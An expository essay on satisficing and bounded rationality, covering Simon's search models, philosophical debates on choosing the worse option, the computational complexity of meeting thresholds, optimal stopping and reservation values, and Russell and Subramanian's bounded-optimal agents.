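White picks a move that leads to one of these positions if Black replies in a certain way, and then considers Black's other replies. Some of these replies lead to positions that White had not thought of but now recognises as winning, and White adds them to the group. If Black has a reply that avoids a clear loss, White drops the move and tries another. White stops searching after finding a move that wins against every reply, without checking whether another move would win faster.

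This is how Simon cut the number of lines of play from about 10^24 to fewer than 100 when looking eight moves ahead for each player in his two middle-game chess positions.

Only part of that saving comes from looking for a good move instead of the best one. With about thirty-two legal moves at each turn, White must have an answer to everything Black can do, but needs only one answer to each move. That leaves 32^8 lines, or about 10^12. To get from there to 100, White must be able to ignore nearly all of Black's replies or see that a position is won long before the eighth move. Fewer than 100 lines means an average of fewer than two replies per turn. A large part of the saving therefore depends on the player's knowledge of chess, and a beginner who adopted the same threshold would not get it.

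Simon himself said that the method helps only if the player can recognise a good share of the positions that really are won. He thought that the opening might need a different method, in which the player gives every position a numerical value. Two positions are also very little evidence. A quiet position may contain no clearly winning line, and White then has to settle for less, such as an extra pawn.

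### An organism looking for food

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon worked out how simple an agent could be and still survive. He imagined an organism that needs only food. Its world is bare except for scattered heaps of food, each large enough for one meal. The organism wanders at random until it sees a heap, goes straight to it, eats, and rests until it has to search again.

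The world is a system of branching paths, and the organism's chances depend on four numbers:

- p is the share of branch points that have food.
- d is the number of paths leading on from each branch point.
- v is the number of moves ahead that the organism can see.
- H is the number of moves it can make between meals before it starves.

Each move brings d^v new points into view at the limit of the organism's vision. The probability that none of them has food is (1 − p) raised to the power d^v. Since the organism needs v moves to reach any food that it sees there, it has H − v moves in which to find some. Therefore

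probability of starving before the next meal = (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v)

This slightly overstates the danger, because it leaves out any food that the organism can see at the start.

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each point, and the organism can see three moves ahead and survive for 103 moves. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, so the organism sees 100,000 points in the 100 moves it has for searching. Its probability of starving is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000. An organism that could see only the point it was on would have about a 1% chance of surviving to its next meal.

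This risk is for a single meal, and over 1,000 meals it adds up to more than 4%. If the organism could see four moves ahead, its risk per meal would fall to about one in 10^43. But if food were ten times as rare, an organism that saw the original three moves ahead would starve before its next meal 37% of the time. The same simple behaviour can therefore work almost perfectly or fail disastrously, depending on the environment. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter where resources are rare.

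The organism never compares two heaps of food, and it has no utility function. According to Fiori (2016), in *Bounded Rationality and Social Relationships in Simon's Perspective*, it can even have several conflicting needs without calculating trade-offs between them, as long as it has some way of deciding which takes priority. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, reads the model as a proof that an agent can choose well with very little calculation if its way of choosing suits its surroundings, not as a description of how real animals or people decide.

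Simon turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", which he reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle where every door locks behind him. He can see five or six rooms ahead through glass doors, and now and then a room contains a meal. At first any meal will do. One day he finds dark rye bread on the table, realises that he would prefer white, and walks on. His threshold has risen, and from then on he spends more of his day searching. Fiori points out that later failures lower the threshold again.

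### Rules that resemble satisficing

Simon discusses a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He raises the objection that a rational seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even though both are satisfactory.

One of his answers is that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers often come one at a time and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. His other answer is that payoffs of 1 and 0 may be a fair approximation of the seller's real utility, if extra money matters much less once the price is high enough.

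These answers point to two different theories. On the second, the seller maximises a step-shaped utility function, which is flat below $15,000, jumps there, and is flat again above it. When outcomes are certain, this seller behaves like a satisficer, since the first acceptable offer already has the highest possible utility. When outcomes are uncertain, the two behave differently. Suppose one buyer has a 90% chance of completing the purchase at an acceptable price, and another has a 95% chance. A satisficer who regards 90% as good enough stops at the first buyer, while a seller with a step-shaped utility function prefers the second and must then check whether anyone else has a 96% chance.

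Simon's 1955 paper partly mixes a theory of search with a theory of what the agent wants. He writes that an agent whose search succeeds can be certain that more information would not improve its choice. That is true if the agent cares only about the payoffs of 1 and 0, but not if it would have preferred $25,000. The rest of the paper makes more sense as a theory of search, because a threshold that rises after every success is much easier to understand as a rule for when to stop looking than as a description of what the agent wants.

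Satisficing also differs from settling for an option within some fixed distance of the best. A seller who insists on a price within $1,000 of the best obtainable cannot judge an offer of $16,000 without some idea of what the best is. A satisficer with a threshold of $15,000 only has to compare the offer with that threshold. If the best obtainable price is $25,000, the satisficer accepts $16,000 and the other seller should not. If nobody will pay more than $14,500, an offer of $14,000 is close enough to the best for the other seller but still below the satisficer's threshold.

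Some philosophers use "satisficing" in another sense, to mean knowingly choosing the worse of two available options. The rules are easiest to compare when both offers arrive on the same day.

| Rule | Only $16,000 offered so far | $16,000 and $25,000 offered on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, as Simon describes the seller | Accept | Take $25,000 |
| Maximising a step-shaped utility function | Accept | Take either |
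| Coming within $1,000 of the best price | Depends on the best obtainable price | Take $25,000, unless a still better price is obtainable |
| Knowingly settling for less | Accept | May take $16,000 |

In the appendix to Simon's paper, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on one day accepts the highest. The seller uses the threshold to decide when to stop searching, and it gives no reason to turn down the better of two offers already received.

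### Knowingly choosing the worse option

The American philosopher Michael Slote defended this last kind of choice in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984) and *Beyond Optimizing* (1989). In one of his examples, an office worker has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor completely full. A refrigerator beside the desk holds free snacks. The worker would enjoy one, is not on a diet, and isn't worried about spoiling dinner, but feels no need for a snack and does without. Slote thinks it is perfectly reasonable for the worker to turn down something that would have made the afternoon slightly better, because the afternoon is already good enough.

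Slote chose the example to exclude the usual explanations. The worker isn't saving time or effort, since the refrigerator is within reach, and doesn't believe self-denial is good for character. If the choice is still rational, then rationality does not always require people to choose what is best for them, even when they know what it is and could have it without effort. Slote compares this with morality, where most people think some good acts go beyond duty.

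Michael Byron replied in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998) that satisficing does not provide a rival standard of rationality. An agent may have a reason to settle for less. For example, a seller might accept a fair price to finish the sale and get on with moving house. Accepting less money then serves the seller's aims as a whole, and someone who was maximising overall would do the same. If the agent has no such reason, and admits that the other option is better all things considered, Byron sees nothing rational in the choice.

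In *Rational Choice and Moral Agency* (1995), David Schmidtz also thinks that satisficing makes sense as part of a larger plan. People can't pursue all their goals to the limit, so they decide how much is enough in one part of life in order to have time for the others. He distinguishes satisficing from moderation. A moderate person has modest wants and can satisfy them completely. On this view, the office worker may simply not want a snack, in which case going without is the best option and not merely a good enough one.

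Slote can answer that the worker would have enjoyed the snack, and that enjoyment is good for a person whether or not they wanted it beforehand. The disagreement then depends on what makes an option better for someone. If the person's own preferences do, the example fails, because the worker preferred to go without. If something else does, such as pleasure, the worker did pass up a benefit, and Slote still has to explain why that was reasonable. The comparison with morality does not help him much. Acts beyond the call of duty are usually optional because they require a sacrifice, and taking the free snack would have required none.

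The objections are stronger than the defence, but they do little to weaken the case for satisficing as a method of search. An agent with too many options to compare doesn't know which one is better than the option it accepts, so it isn't knowingly turning a better one down. Simon's view is harder to defend in an intermediate case, where a seller with an offer of $16,000 is fairly sure that somebody would pay $25,000 but doesn't know who, or how long it would take to find them. Whether it is reasonable to stop there depends on the time, effort and money further searching would take.

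## When a good enough option is easier to find than the best

A satisficer saves effort only if a satisfactory option turns up well before the best one would. It often does, but this depends on how many options are satisfactory and on what the agent knows about where to look. Writers often assume that a satisfactory option will turn up early. In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, for example, Hansson and Mayer (2013) observe that finding the shortest solution takes exponential time in most applications, and that users prefer satisficing solutions, "which can be achieved quickly".

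### Searching at random

Suppose an agent can tell whether an option is satisfactory but has no idea where the satisfactory ones are. It can draw options at random until it finds one. If a share p of the options is satisfactory, and each draw is equally likely to produce any option, the agent needs 1/p draws on average. The chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)^n, so for a 99% chance of success the agent needs

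n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

draws, rounded up. When p is small, this is about 4.6/p.

An agent that would accept anything in the top 1% needs 459 draws. The total number of options does not appear in the formula, so 459 draws are enough whether there are ten thousand plans or 10^60. This is probably the best argument for satisficing when there are too many options to compare. An agent that draws 459 times without success also has good evidence that fewer than 1% of the options are satisfactory.

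If only one option in 10^12 is satisfactory, an agent needs about 4.6 trillion random draws to have a 99% chance of finding one, which would take 146 years at a thousand draws per second. The agent could aim for the top 1% instead, but those options may be worth very little.

A lock with forty two-way switches has about 1.1 trillion settings, and only one opens it. Someone who tries 459 settings at random has a 98% chance of finding one with at least twenty-eight switches right. Fewer than 1% of settings are that close, but the lock stays shut unless all forty switches are right. A high rank means only that most other options are no better, so a high-ranking option can still be worthless if nearly all the options are.

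*The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) defines a more forgiving family of such problems, in which any setting with up to some number of errors succeeds and all others are equally bad. For the lock with forty switches, a little tolerance makes an enormous difference:

| Wrong switches allowed | Settings that open the lock | Random draws needed on average |
|---|---|---|
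| 0 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 760,099 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 1.2 billion | 900 |
| 12 | 9.1 billion | 121 |

The lock is an extreme case, but a high-ranking option can be far from the best in ordinary problems too. If fifty cities are placed at random in a square 100 kilometres on a side, a tour that visits them in random order is about 2,600 kilometres long on average, and the shortest is typically about 570. A tour that only just makes the top 1% is still about 2,250 kilometres long, roughly four times the shortest, because nearly all the possible tours are long.

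### Reaching a fixed threshold

Random draws make no use of a problem's structure, but a good algorithm might. Even for such an algorithm, reaching a threshold is not in general easier than finding the best option. Computer scientists call the question "is there an option worth at least k?" the decision version of an optimisation problem. Anyone who could answer it quickly for every k could usually find the best option quickly too.

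Suppose a shopper with a fixed budget is choosing among fifty indivisible goods, and the utility of a basket is always a whole number up to a million. The shopper asks whether any affordable basket reaches 500,000, then asks the same about 750,000 or 250,000 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After twenty answers, the shopper knows the highest utility available. The shopper then crosses one good off the list and asks whether any affordable basket of the remaining goods still reaches that figure. If not, the shopper puts the good back. After the shopper has tested all fifty goods this way, those still on the list form the best basket. Seventy answers are therefore enough to solve this knapsack problem. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time method can answer every question of this kind unless P = NP.

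Finding a satisfactory option is no easier than deciding whether one exists. If a method always found a satisfactory basket within a known time whenever there was one, a shopper could run it for that long and, if it found nothing, conclude that there was none.

A satisficer does not have to prove that nothing better exists. Adding up the distances is enough to show that a tour meets a threshold, whereas proving that it is the shortest may take years of computing, as it did for the British pubs. This saves a lot of work, but the agent must still find a satisfactory option first.

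Settling for a good enough option does not always make a problem tractable, which psychologists have sometimes overlooked. Gigerenzer and others suggest that people escape intractability by making choices that are merely good enough. In reply, *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) considers an agent who has to satisfy only a chosen number of the conditions, called clauses, in a logical formula. This is still intractable in general, since the chosen number might be all of them. The paper also points out that satisfying every clause is sometimes easy. If each clause mentions at most two variables, a computer can find out in polynomial time whether all the clauses can be true together. If they cannot, finding the largest number that can be true together is NP-hard, though reaching a fairly low number is tractable.

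Meeting a very low standard can be as hard as finding the best option. In game theory, a pure Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is the best response to what the others are doing. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) replaces this with about the weakest requirement possible, that no player's action be the worst response. Finding a combination that meets this requirement is computationally equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium. This is obvious when each player has two actions, because avoiding the worst means choosing the best, but it also holds when players have more. A single player who knew what the others would do could easily avoid the worst action, but it is hard to find a combination in which every player does so at once. Lowering the standard does sometimes help, as the paper also describes a class of games with many actions in which the weaker requirement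 is easy to meet and an equilibrium is still hard to find.

### How difficulty depends on the threshold

A shopper can get at least half of the highest possible utility with very little work. The shopper first rules out any good that costs more than the whole budget, then picks goods in order of utility per dollar, starting with the highest, until the next one does not fit the remaining budget. The shopper then takes either this basket or the good that did not fit, whichever has more utility.

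The shopper's choice has at least half the utility of the best affordable basket. Suppose the shopper could overspend and add the good that did not fit. The enlarged basket would cost more than the budget and contain the goods with the most utility per dollar, so no affordable basket could have more utility. Its utility is the sum of the original basket's utility and the added good's, and the shopper chose the larger of these, which is at least half the sum.

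This calculation also shows which thresholds are easy to meet, which are impossible, and which require more thought. The shopper with $10 to spend picks the $6 good with a utility of 9 and then cannot afford a $5 good with a utility of 7. The shopper can therefore reach a utility of 9 immediately but cannot exceed 9 + 7 = 16, so only a threshold between 9 and 16 requires more thought. Since a computer can get within 1% of the best basket in polynomial time, the hard thresholds in large knapsack problems are all very close to the maximum.

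In 3-SAT, difficulty begins much lower. A clause such as "A or B or not C" is false only when all three of its parts are false. If the variables are set by coin toss, this happens one time in eight, so on average 7/8 of the clauses are true, or 700 in a formula with 800. A computer can guarantee at least 700 by fixing one variable at a time. For each variable, it calculates the average number of true clauses under each setting, with the remaining variables left to chance, and keeps the setting with the higher average. The average never falls, and once every variable is fixed, it equals the number of true clauses.

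Higher thresholds can be intractable, as a short construction shows. It starts with a hard formula of 100 clauses and adds 100 blocks of eight clauses. Each block has three new variables of its own and contains every possible pattern of "A" or "not A", "B" or "not B", and "C" or "not C". Exactly one clause in each block is always false, whatever the values of A, B and C, so 700 of the 800 added clauses are true. Satisfying 800 of the 900 clauses, or about 89%, therefore requires satisfying all 100 original ones. Adding more blocks brings the hard threshold arbitrarily close to 7/8. *P-Optimal Algorithms Revisited* credits Lieberherr and Specker (1981) with the result that any fixed share of the total above 7/8 is NP-hard to reach.

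In this construction, however, 89% is also the best that anyone could do. Håstad proved in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (2001) that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8, even for formulas in which every clause can be true at once. An agent aiming for 88% may therefore know that satisfactory assignments and much better ones exist, yet have no efficient method that is certain to find one. In a small formula, trying a few random assignments will often turn up one that reaches 88%, but this typically becomes very rare as formulas grow.

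Håstad also studied conditions that each require either an odd or an even number of three given switches to be on. A random setting satisfies half of these on average. If all the conditions can hold together, a computer can find a setting that satisfies them in polynomial time, using the school method of eliminating one unknown after another. But if only 99% can hold together, the inconsistent conditions make elimination unreliable, and finding a setting guaranteed to satisfy even 51% is NP-hard.

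Some problems become abruptly harder once the target passes a certain percentage of the maximum. *Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* describes a class of problems for which a computer can reach nearly every percentage below that point in polynomial time, while reaching nearly every percentage above it is NP-hard. Arora notes in a survey that for many NP-hard problems, including finding cliques and colouring networks, reaching certain reasonable percentages of the best solution is no easier than finding the best one.

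These results all concern worst cases. For randomly generated 3-SAT formulas, the difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. According to *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008), a solution very probably exists when this ratio is small and very probably does not when it is large. The change comes somewhere between 3.52 and 4.51, and the hard formulas have ratios near that point. Timetables seem to behave similarly. A school with plenty of spare rooms can fit its lessons in easily, and one with far too few can usually see that it cannot, but a school with only just enough rooms has to work hard to find a timetable that fits.

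### Simon's comparison with linear programming

Simon drew on linear programming, a method for choosing quantities subject to limits, to argue that satisficing simplifies choice. A plan is feasible if it stays within the limits, and a feasible plan is optimal if no other has a higher payoff. Simon proposed treating the aspiration level as one more limit. The agent then only has to find a feasible plan, without checking whether another has a higher payoff.

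For example, a factory has 100 days of labour and 150 tonnes of steel. A trailer takes two days and one tonne and earns $3,000. A boiler takes one day and three tonnes and earns $4,000. If the owner wants at least $200,000, the conditions are:

- 2 × trailers + boilers ≤ 100
- trailers + 3 × boilers ≤ 150
- 3 × trailers + 4 × boilers ≥ 200

A plan of fifty boilers and no trailers meets all three requirements, so the owner can stop searching. The best plan, thirty trailers and forty boilers, earns $250,000.

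Finding a feasible plan can take fewer steps than finding the best one, but computers can do either in polynomial time. In fact, solving a single feasibility problem is enough to find the best plan. Suppose the owner values labour at $1,000 a day and steel at $1,000 a tonne. A trailer then uses $3,000 worth of resources and a boiler $4,000 worth, exactly what each earns. All the resources together are worth $250,000, so no plan can earn more than that. Every linear programme that has a best plan also has prices that prove it is the best in this way. The owner can therefore search for a plan and a set of prices together, with the extra condition that the plan's earnings equal the value of the resources. This is a feasibility problem roughly twice the size of the original, and any solution to it includes an optimal plan.

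Simon was writing before computer scientists had defined P and NP, and his examples from two decades later fit the theory better. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, he used the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements as an example of a problem whose best solution a computer can find, using linear programming. His example of a problem with no practical way to find the best solution was the travelling salesman problem.

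The comparison also breaks down when quantities must be whole numbers, as they must for a factory that can't sell half a boiler. Then even finding a feasible plan is NP-hard in general. Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, shows this by translating logical formulas into inequalities. If each variable is 1 when true and 0 when false, the clause "A or B or not C" becomes

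A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 1

A plan that meets all the inequalities is an assignment that satisfies all the clauses, so finding one is hard even though there is no payoff to maximise.

Velupillai concludes that satisficing is a more general problem than optimising, rather than a simplified form of it. Simon took a less formal view. In a 2000 letter to Velupillai, he described worst-case complexity as one of several outer limits on what people can do, and said he was more interested in how they cope well inside those limits. The two positions are compatible. Meeting a fixed threshold can be intractable, but Simon's agent may lower its threshold when the search goes badly, and nobody can prove that a problem is hard for an agent that is free to change the problem.

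Even when a threshold makes a problem easier, the agent may need a method designed to use the threshold. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) studies games in which two players take turns and each move adds a penalty to a running total, with later penalties counting for less. The obvious way to check whether a player can keep the total below a threshold is to compute the best achievable total with a standard method called value iteration, then compare it with the threshold. In the worst case, this takes as long as optimising. A method that tracks only whether the running total is on course to meet the threshold provably needs fewer steps than value iteration.

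### When the search is short

People do find acceptable flats, jobs and routes, so the problems they face must usually be easier than the worst cases. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine the idea that evolution has equipped people with simple heuristics that work well enough. They prove that finding a suitable set of heuristics is itself intractable, even if the heuristics only have to reach a modest average standard. They suggest that the world must be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks, but accept that this is not yet an explanation.

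Satisficing works well when satisfactory options are plentiful, as the calculations for random search show. The agent must also be able to recognise them, and this matters more when they are rare. Suppose an employer's test passes every good candidate and wrongly passes 1% of the others. If one candidate in ten is good, the first to pass is good 92% of the time. If one in a thousand is good, the employer must search for a long time, and the first to pass is good only 9% of the time. An unreliable test is a problem for a maximiser too, but a satisficer stops looking as soon as the test wrongly passes a candidate.

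An agent that knows where to look can find a satisfactory option even when such options are rare. A safe with a six-digit code has a million possible codes, only one of which works. Suppose a burglar correctly guesses that the code is the owner's date of birth and that the owner is between twenty and eighty. The burglar then has about 22,000 dates to try and will need about 11,000 attempts on average instead of 500,000. Partial feedback helps even more. If each switch on the forty-switch lock clicked when it was in the right position, the lock would take at most forty moves to open.

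The same is true of the fifty cities. A driver who always goes to the nearest unvisited city typically gets a tour of about 700 kilometres, which no realistic number of random draws would match. The rule produces only one tour, but that tour will usually be good enough if the driver's threshold is 750 kilometres. Chess players also depend on the order in which they consider their options. Simon reports that experts remember many common patterns of pieces and how to respond to them, which lets them look at promising moves first.

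## Whether satisficing is optimisation with search costs counted

Looking for a better option takes time, effort or money. A person who rents the first good enough flat may expect that another month of viewings wouldn't improve the choice enough to be worth it. If so, satisficing could be a form of optimisation that takes the burden of searching into account. This is provably true in the simplest search problems, where no strategy does better on average than taking the first option above a certain threshold.

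### The reservation value

Suppose a house seller receives offers one at a time. Each offer costs c to obtain, in advertising and time, and its size does not depend on earlier offers. The seller knows how likely offers of each size are and can keep collecting them indefinitely. After rejecting an offer, the seller is in the same position as at the start, apart from costs that can't be recovered. The best threshold for accepting an offer therefore never changes.

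Let r be the expected result of searching on in the best possible way, after paying for the search. The seller should accept an offer X if it is greater than r and reject it if it is smaller. Searching on means paying c and ending up with X or r, whichever is greater, so on average

r = E[max(X, r)] − c

Subtracting r from both sides and moving c across gives

E[max(X − r, 0)] = c

The left side is the average amount by which the next offer will beat r, the reservation value, with offers below r counting as zero improvement. The seller should stop once the offer in hand reaches r, because the expected improvement from one more offer would not exceed its cost.

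If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the left side equals (1 − r)²/2, so r = 1 − √(2c). At a cost of 0.02 per offer, r is 0.8. One offer in five is that high, so the seller needs five on average. The accepted offer averages 0.9 and the five offers cost 0.1, which leaves a net gain of 0.8.

If offers range from $15,000 to $25,000 and each costs $200 to obtain, the seller should hold out for at least $23,000. Simon's seller, who regards $15,000 as acceptable, would be wrong to take $16,000 unless each further offer cost at least $4,050.

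A seller who uses the wrong threshold may lose very little. Suppose each offer really costs 0.005, so the best threshold is 0.9 and yields 0.9. A seller who thinks the cost is 0.02, and therefore sets the threshold at 0.8, still gets 0.875.

| Threshold | Offers needed on average | Net gain at a cost of 0.02 | Net gain at a cost of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
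| 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.575 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −1.005 | 0.495 |

With a threshold of t, the expected loss compared with the best threshold, r, is (t − r)²/(2(1 − t)). Small errors matter little because the loss depends on the square of the error. Setting the threshold too high is worse than setting it too low by the same amount, and a seller who insists on 0.99 can spend more on the search than the house sells for.

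### Simon's house seller

Simon worked out an optimal threshold himself. Artinger and colleagues credit the appendix to his 1955 paper with the first model of search by an agent who knows the distribution of offers. George Stigler popularised the subject among economists six years later.

In Simon's model, a house seller sets an acceptance price each day and takes the highest offer above it. If no offer is high enough, the seller sets a new price the next day. Searching costs nothing in this model, so something else has to make the seller stop. In Simon's simplest version, there is a final day on which the seller will accept a price low enough to guarantee a sale. He proves that the best acceptance price on any earlier day equals the price the seller can expect to get by keeping the house that day and setting all later acceptance prices optimally.

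The seller can find these prices by working backwards. Suppose one offer between $15,000 and $25,000 arrives each day for five days. On the last day the seller takes whatever offer comes, which is $20,000 on average, so on the fourth day the seller should accept anything above $20,000. The expected price with two days left is $21,250, so that is the threshold for the third day. The thresholds for the second and first days are about $21,950 and $22,420.

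The seller's threshold falls every day, as it does in Simon's account when agents have trouble finding satisfactory options. But this seller knows the distribution of offers from the start and learns nothing from a bad one, so the threshold falls only because fewer days are left.

Simon did not think that people choose this way. A seller who already has a threshold need only look at the day's offers to use it, but choosing the best threshold requires "virtually complete information" about the offers likely to arrive in every later period. A seller without this information will settle for what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality", starting with a high price and adjusting it as offers come in, without calculating probabilities.

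### Options that differ from the start

Unlike a house seller, who can't control which offer comes next, a job seeker can decide where to apply first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman found the best strategy for a problem of this kind. An agent called Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. For each box, she knows the probability distribution of the prize, the cost of opening the box, and how long she will have to wait for the result. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but can keep only the best prize she has found.

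Weitzman gives each box its own reservation value, using the equation above with an adjustment for the delay. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value. She should stop when her best prize so far is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At the assumed interest rate, developing only the first is worth 55.5 and developing only the second is worth 19.7. But the company should start with the second, because its reservation value is about 58.0, against 55.8 for the first. The company then pays for the first only if the second fails. Starting with the second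 is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the first.

This result gives strong support to anyone who wants to treat satisficing as optimisation. Weitzman's method finds Pandora's best strategy for thirty boxes using only thirty numbers, each of which depends on a single box. The more obvious method is to work out what she should do for every set of boxes that might still be closed, and thirty boxes give more than a billion such sets.

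But Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". It assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, that Pandora opens them one at a time, and that no new boxes appear. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the agent take a box without looking inside, as people do when they accept a job without visiting the office. This can change both the best search order and the best stopping rule. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation values are still optimal for many agents who learn about the distributions as they search.

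### What the seller has to know

Simon's objection about information needs a qualification. The equation for r uses only the offers above r, so the seller does not need to know how low the bad offers can be. But the best offers are often the rarest, and a seller with little experience knows least about them.

Suppose ordinary offers still range from $15,000 to $25,000 and cost $200 each, but one offer in a hundred comes from someone who will pay $100,000 for this particular house. The reservation value rises from $23,000 to $80,000. A seller who keeps the old threshold makes about $26,700 on average after costs, a third of what the best threshold would yield. Yet after fifty offers, there is still a 60% chance that the seller has never met one of these buyers. Small errors in the threshold cost little, but a seller can make a very large one even after seeing what seems like plenty of offers.

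Someone who cannot list the possible buyers could still put personal probabilities into the equation, and the resulting threshold would be optimal given those probabilities. It could still be a poor threshold, because probabilities can be consistent without being accurate, as Binmore argued about Savage's theory.

The agent must also know the cost of searching. Simon accepted that there would be an optimal amount of searching if people could measure this cost in the same units as their payoffs, but he objected that they generally cannot. A flat hunter knows the bus fare to a viewing, but may have little idea how much money it would be worth to avoid another month of uncertainty.

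### The regress

Even an agent with all this information has to do the calculation, which also takes time. For the house seller, the calculation is a line of algebra, but in other problems it can be harder than the original choice.

Suppose a dispatcher has a program that keeps improving a delivery route for as long as it runs, while the drivers wait. Besides finding the shortest route, a dispatcher who counts the drivers' time must decide how long to run the program. Deciding that well requires predicting how quickly the program will improve today's route, and the drivers must wait for the prediction too. Counting that delay creates a third problem, and so on without end.

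The economist John Conlisk sets this out in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996). If X is the decision and Π(X) its payoff, the original problem P is to choose X to make Π(X) as large as possible. Now let T be the amount of thinking, C the cost of each unit of it, and X(T) the decision that results. The second problem, F(P), is to choose T to maximise

E[Π(X(T))] − C × T

Solving F(P) also has a cost. F(F(P)) takes that cost into account, but solving F(F(P)) has a cost too, and so on. Savage had already suspected a "fruitless and endless regression" in 1954. In 1977 the economist Leif Johansen concluded that at some point "a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

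Conlisk thinks that the regress seems to rule out optimisation as the ultimate basis of all behaviour, and that something else, such as learning, has to end it. For practical purposes, he recommends that economists stop at F(P). An agent who solves F(P) thinks for the right length of time but may still make a poor decision, so stopping there does not assume unlimited rationality. But Conlisk also asks why someone who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. Practice might explain it, since a dispatcher who plans routes every morning may gradually discover that ten minutes is about right. This works only if the best amount of thinking stays the same from day to day and the dispatcher settles on it, conditions that Conlisk calls delicate.

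The regress would matter less if each further level offered a smaller improvement. A seller who uses 0.8 when the best threshold is 0.9 loses 0.025, so improving the threshold is not worth more than that. But the seller has to know that the possible improvement is so small. A seller who has never heard of the buyer with $100,000 might stop thinking for the same reason and be badly wrong. In practice an agent ends the regress by judging that more thought is not worthwhile, without having optimised that judgement.

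### The value of computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of thinking as an act with a cost and an expected benefit. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a simple version of their approach. Let V be the expected utility of stopping now and taking the best option found so far, and let κ be the cost of one more step. Then

value of one more step = E[V after the step − V now] − κ

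and the agent should continue while this is positive. If each step reveals another offer for a house, and the seller can still accept earlier ones, this is the same rule as before. The seller stops when the best offer reaches the reservation value.

On this account, whether an agent should keep working on a problem depends on more than how hard the problem is. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* points out that a hard problem may or may not have an obvious next step that is likely to help. A person who quickly gives up on a problem without one may have judged correctly that more work would achieve little.

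An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop searching too soon. Suppose the dispatcher could use a shortcut if a bridge is open and the road beyond it is clear. Each condition is unlikely enough that confirming it alone would not change the route, so neither check seems worth making by itself, although making both might be. The dispatcher could consider pairs or longer sequences of checks, but there would soon be too many to compare. Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best computations is often harder than the decision they are meant to improve.

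### Choosing a program in advance

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to look for the best program instead of the best act or the best sequence of thoughts. A program in this sense is a complete procedure for turning what the agent observes into what it does. For a machine M and a range of environments E, an agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

the l, among all programs M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E)

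where V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in those environments.

No program on an ordinary computer plays perfect chess within tournament time limits. But of the programs that fit on the computer, at least one must have the best expected results, and any such program is a bounded-optimal player.

This also ends the regress for the agent, because V already includes the consequences of every delay, whether the program spends the time comparing moves or deciding how long to compare them. No further penalty needs to be added. A program that spends time on the second task scores well if that is worth the time and badly if it is not.

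A satisficing procedure can be the best program. Suppose an estate agent who has handled thousands of sales calculates that sellers in a certain district should hold out for $23,000. A seller who follows this advice takes the first offer above that threshold without calculating anything. The seller is satisficing with a threshold that the estate agent optimised. This seems the best way to reconcile the two ideas, because satisficing describes how an agent searches, while optimisation can be a way of choosing or judging the procedure it uses. It also answers a fair complaint about Simon's theory. Russell and Subramanian grant that satisficing is useful for describing how agents behave, but say that it never became a general guide to designing them.

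Russell and Subramanian prove that certain simple programs are bounded-optimal, using the example of a machine that sorts letters. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, and it has several reading procedures, the slower ones being more accurate. If it knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If arrivals are unpredictable, it may do better to run a quick procedure first and then slower ones, using the best result it has when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with forty procedures, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure at the most productive arrival rate, with no extra computing power.

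Finding the best program may still be intractable for the designer. John Binder showed that even for the letter sorter, if the designer can learn about arrival times only by asking for one probability at a time, any method needs an exponential number of questions in the worst case. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, the size Russell and Subramanian consider, could hold any of 2^(2^26) programs. That number has about twenty million digits, while the usual estimate for the number of chess games has 121 digits, so the designer has far more options to compare than the player does.

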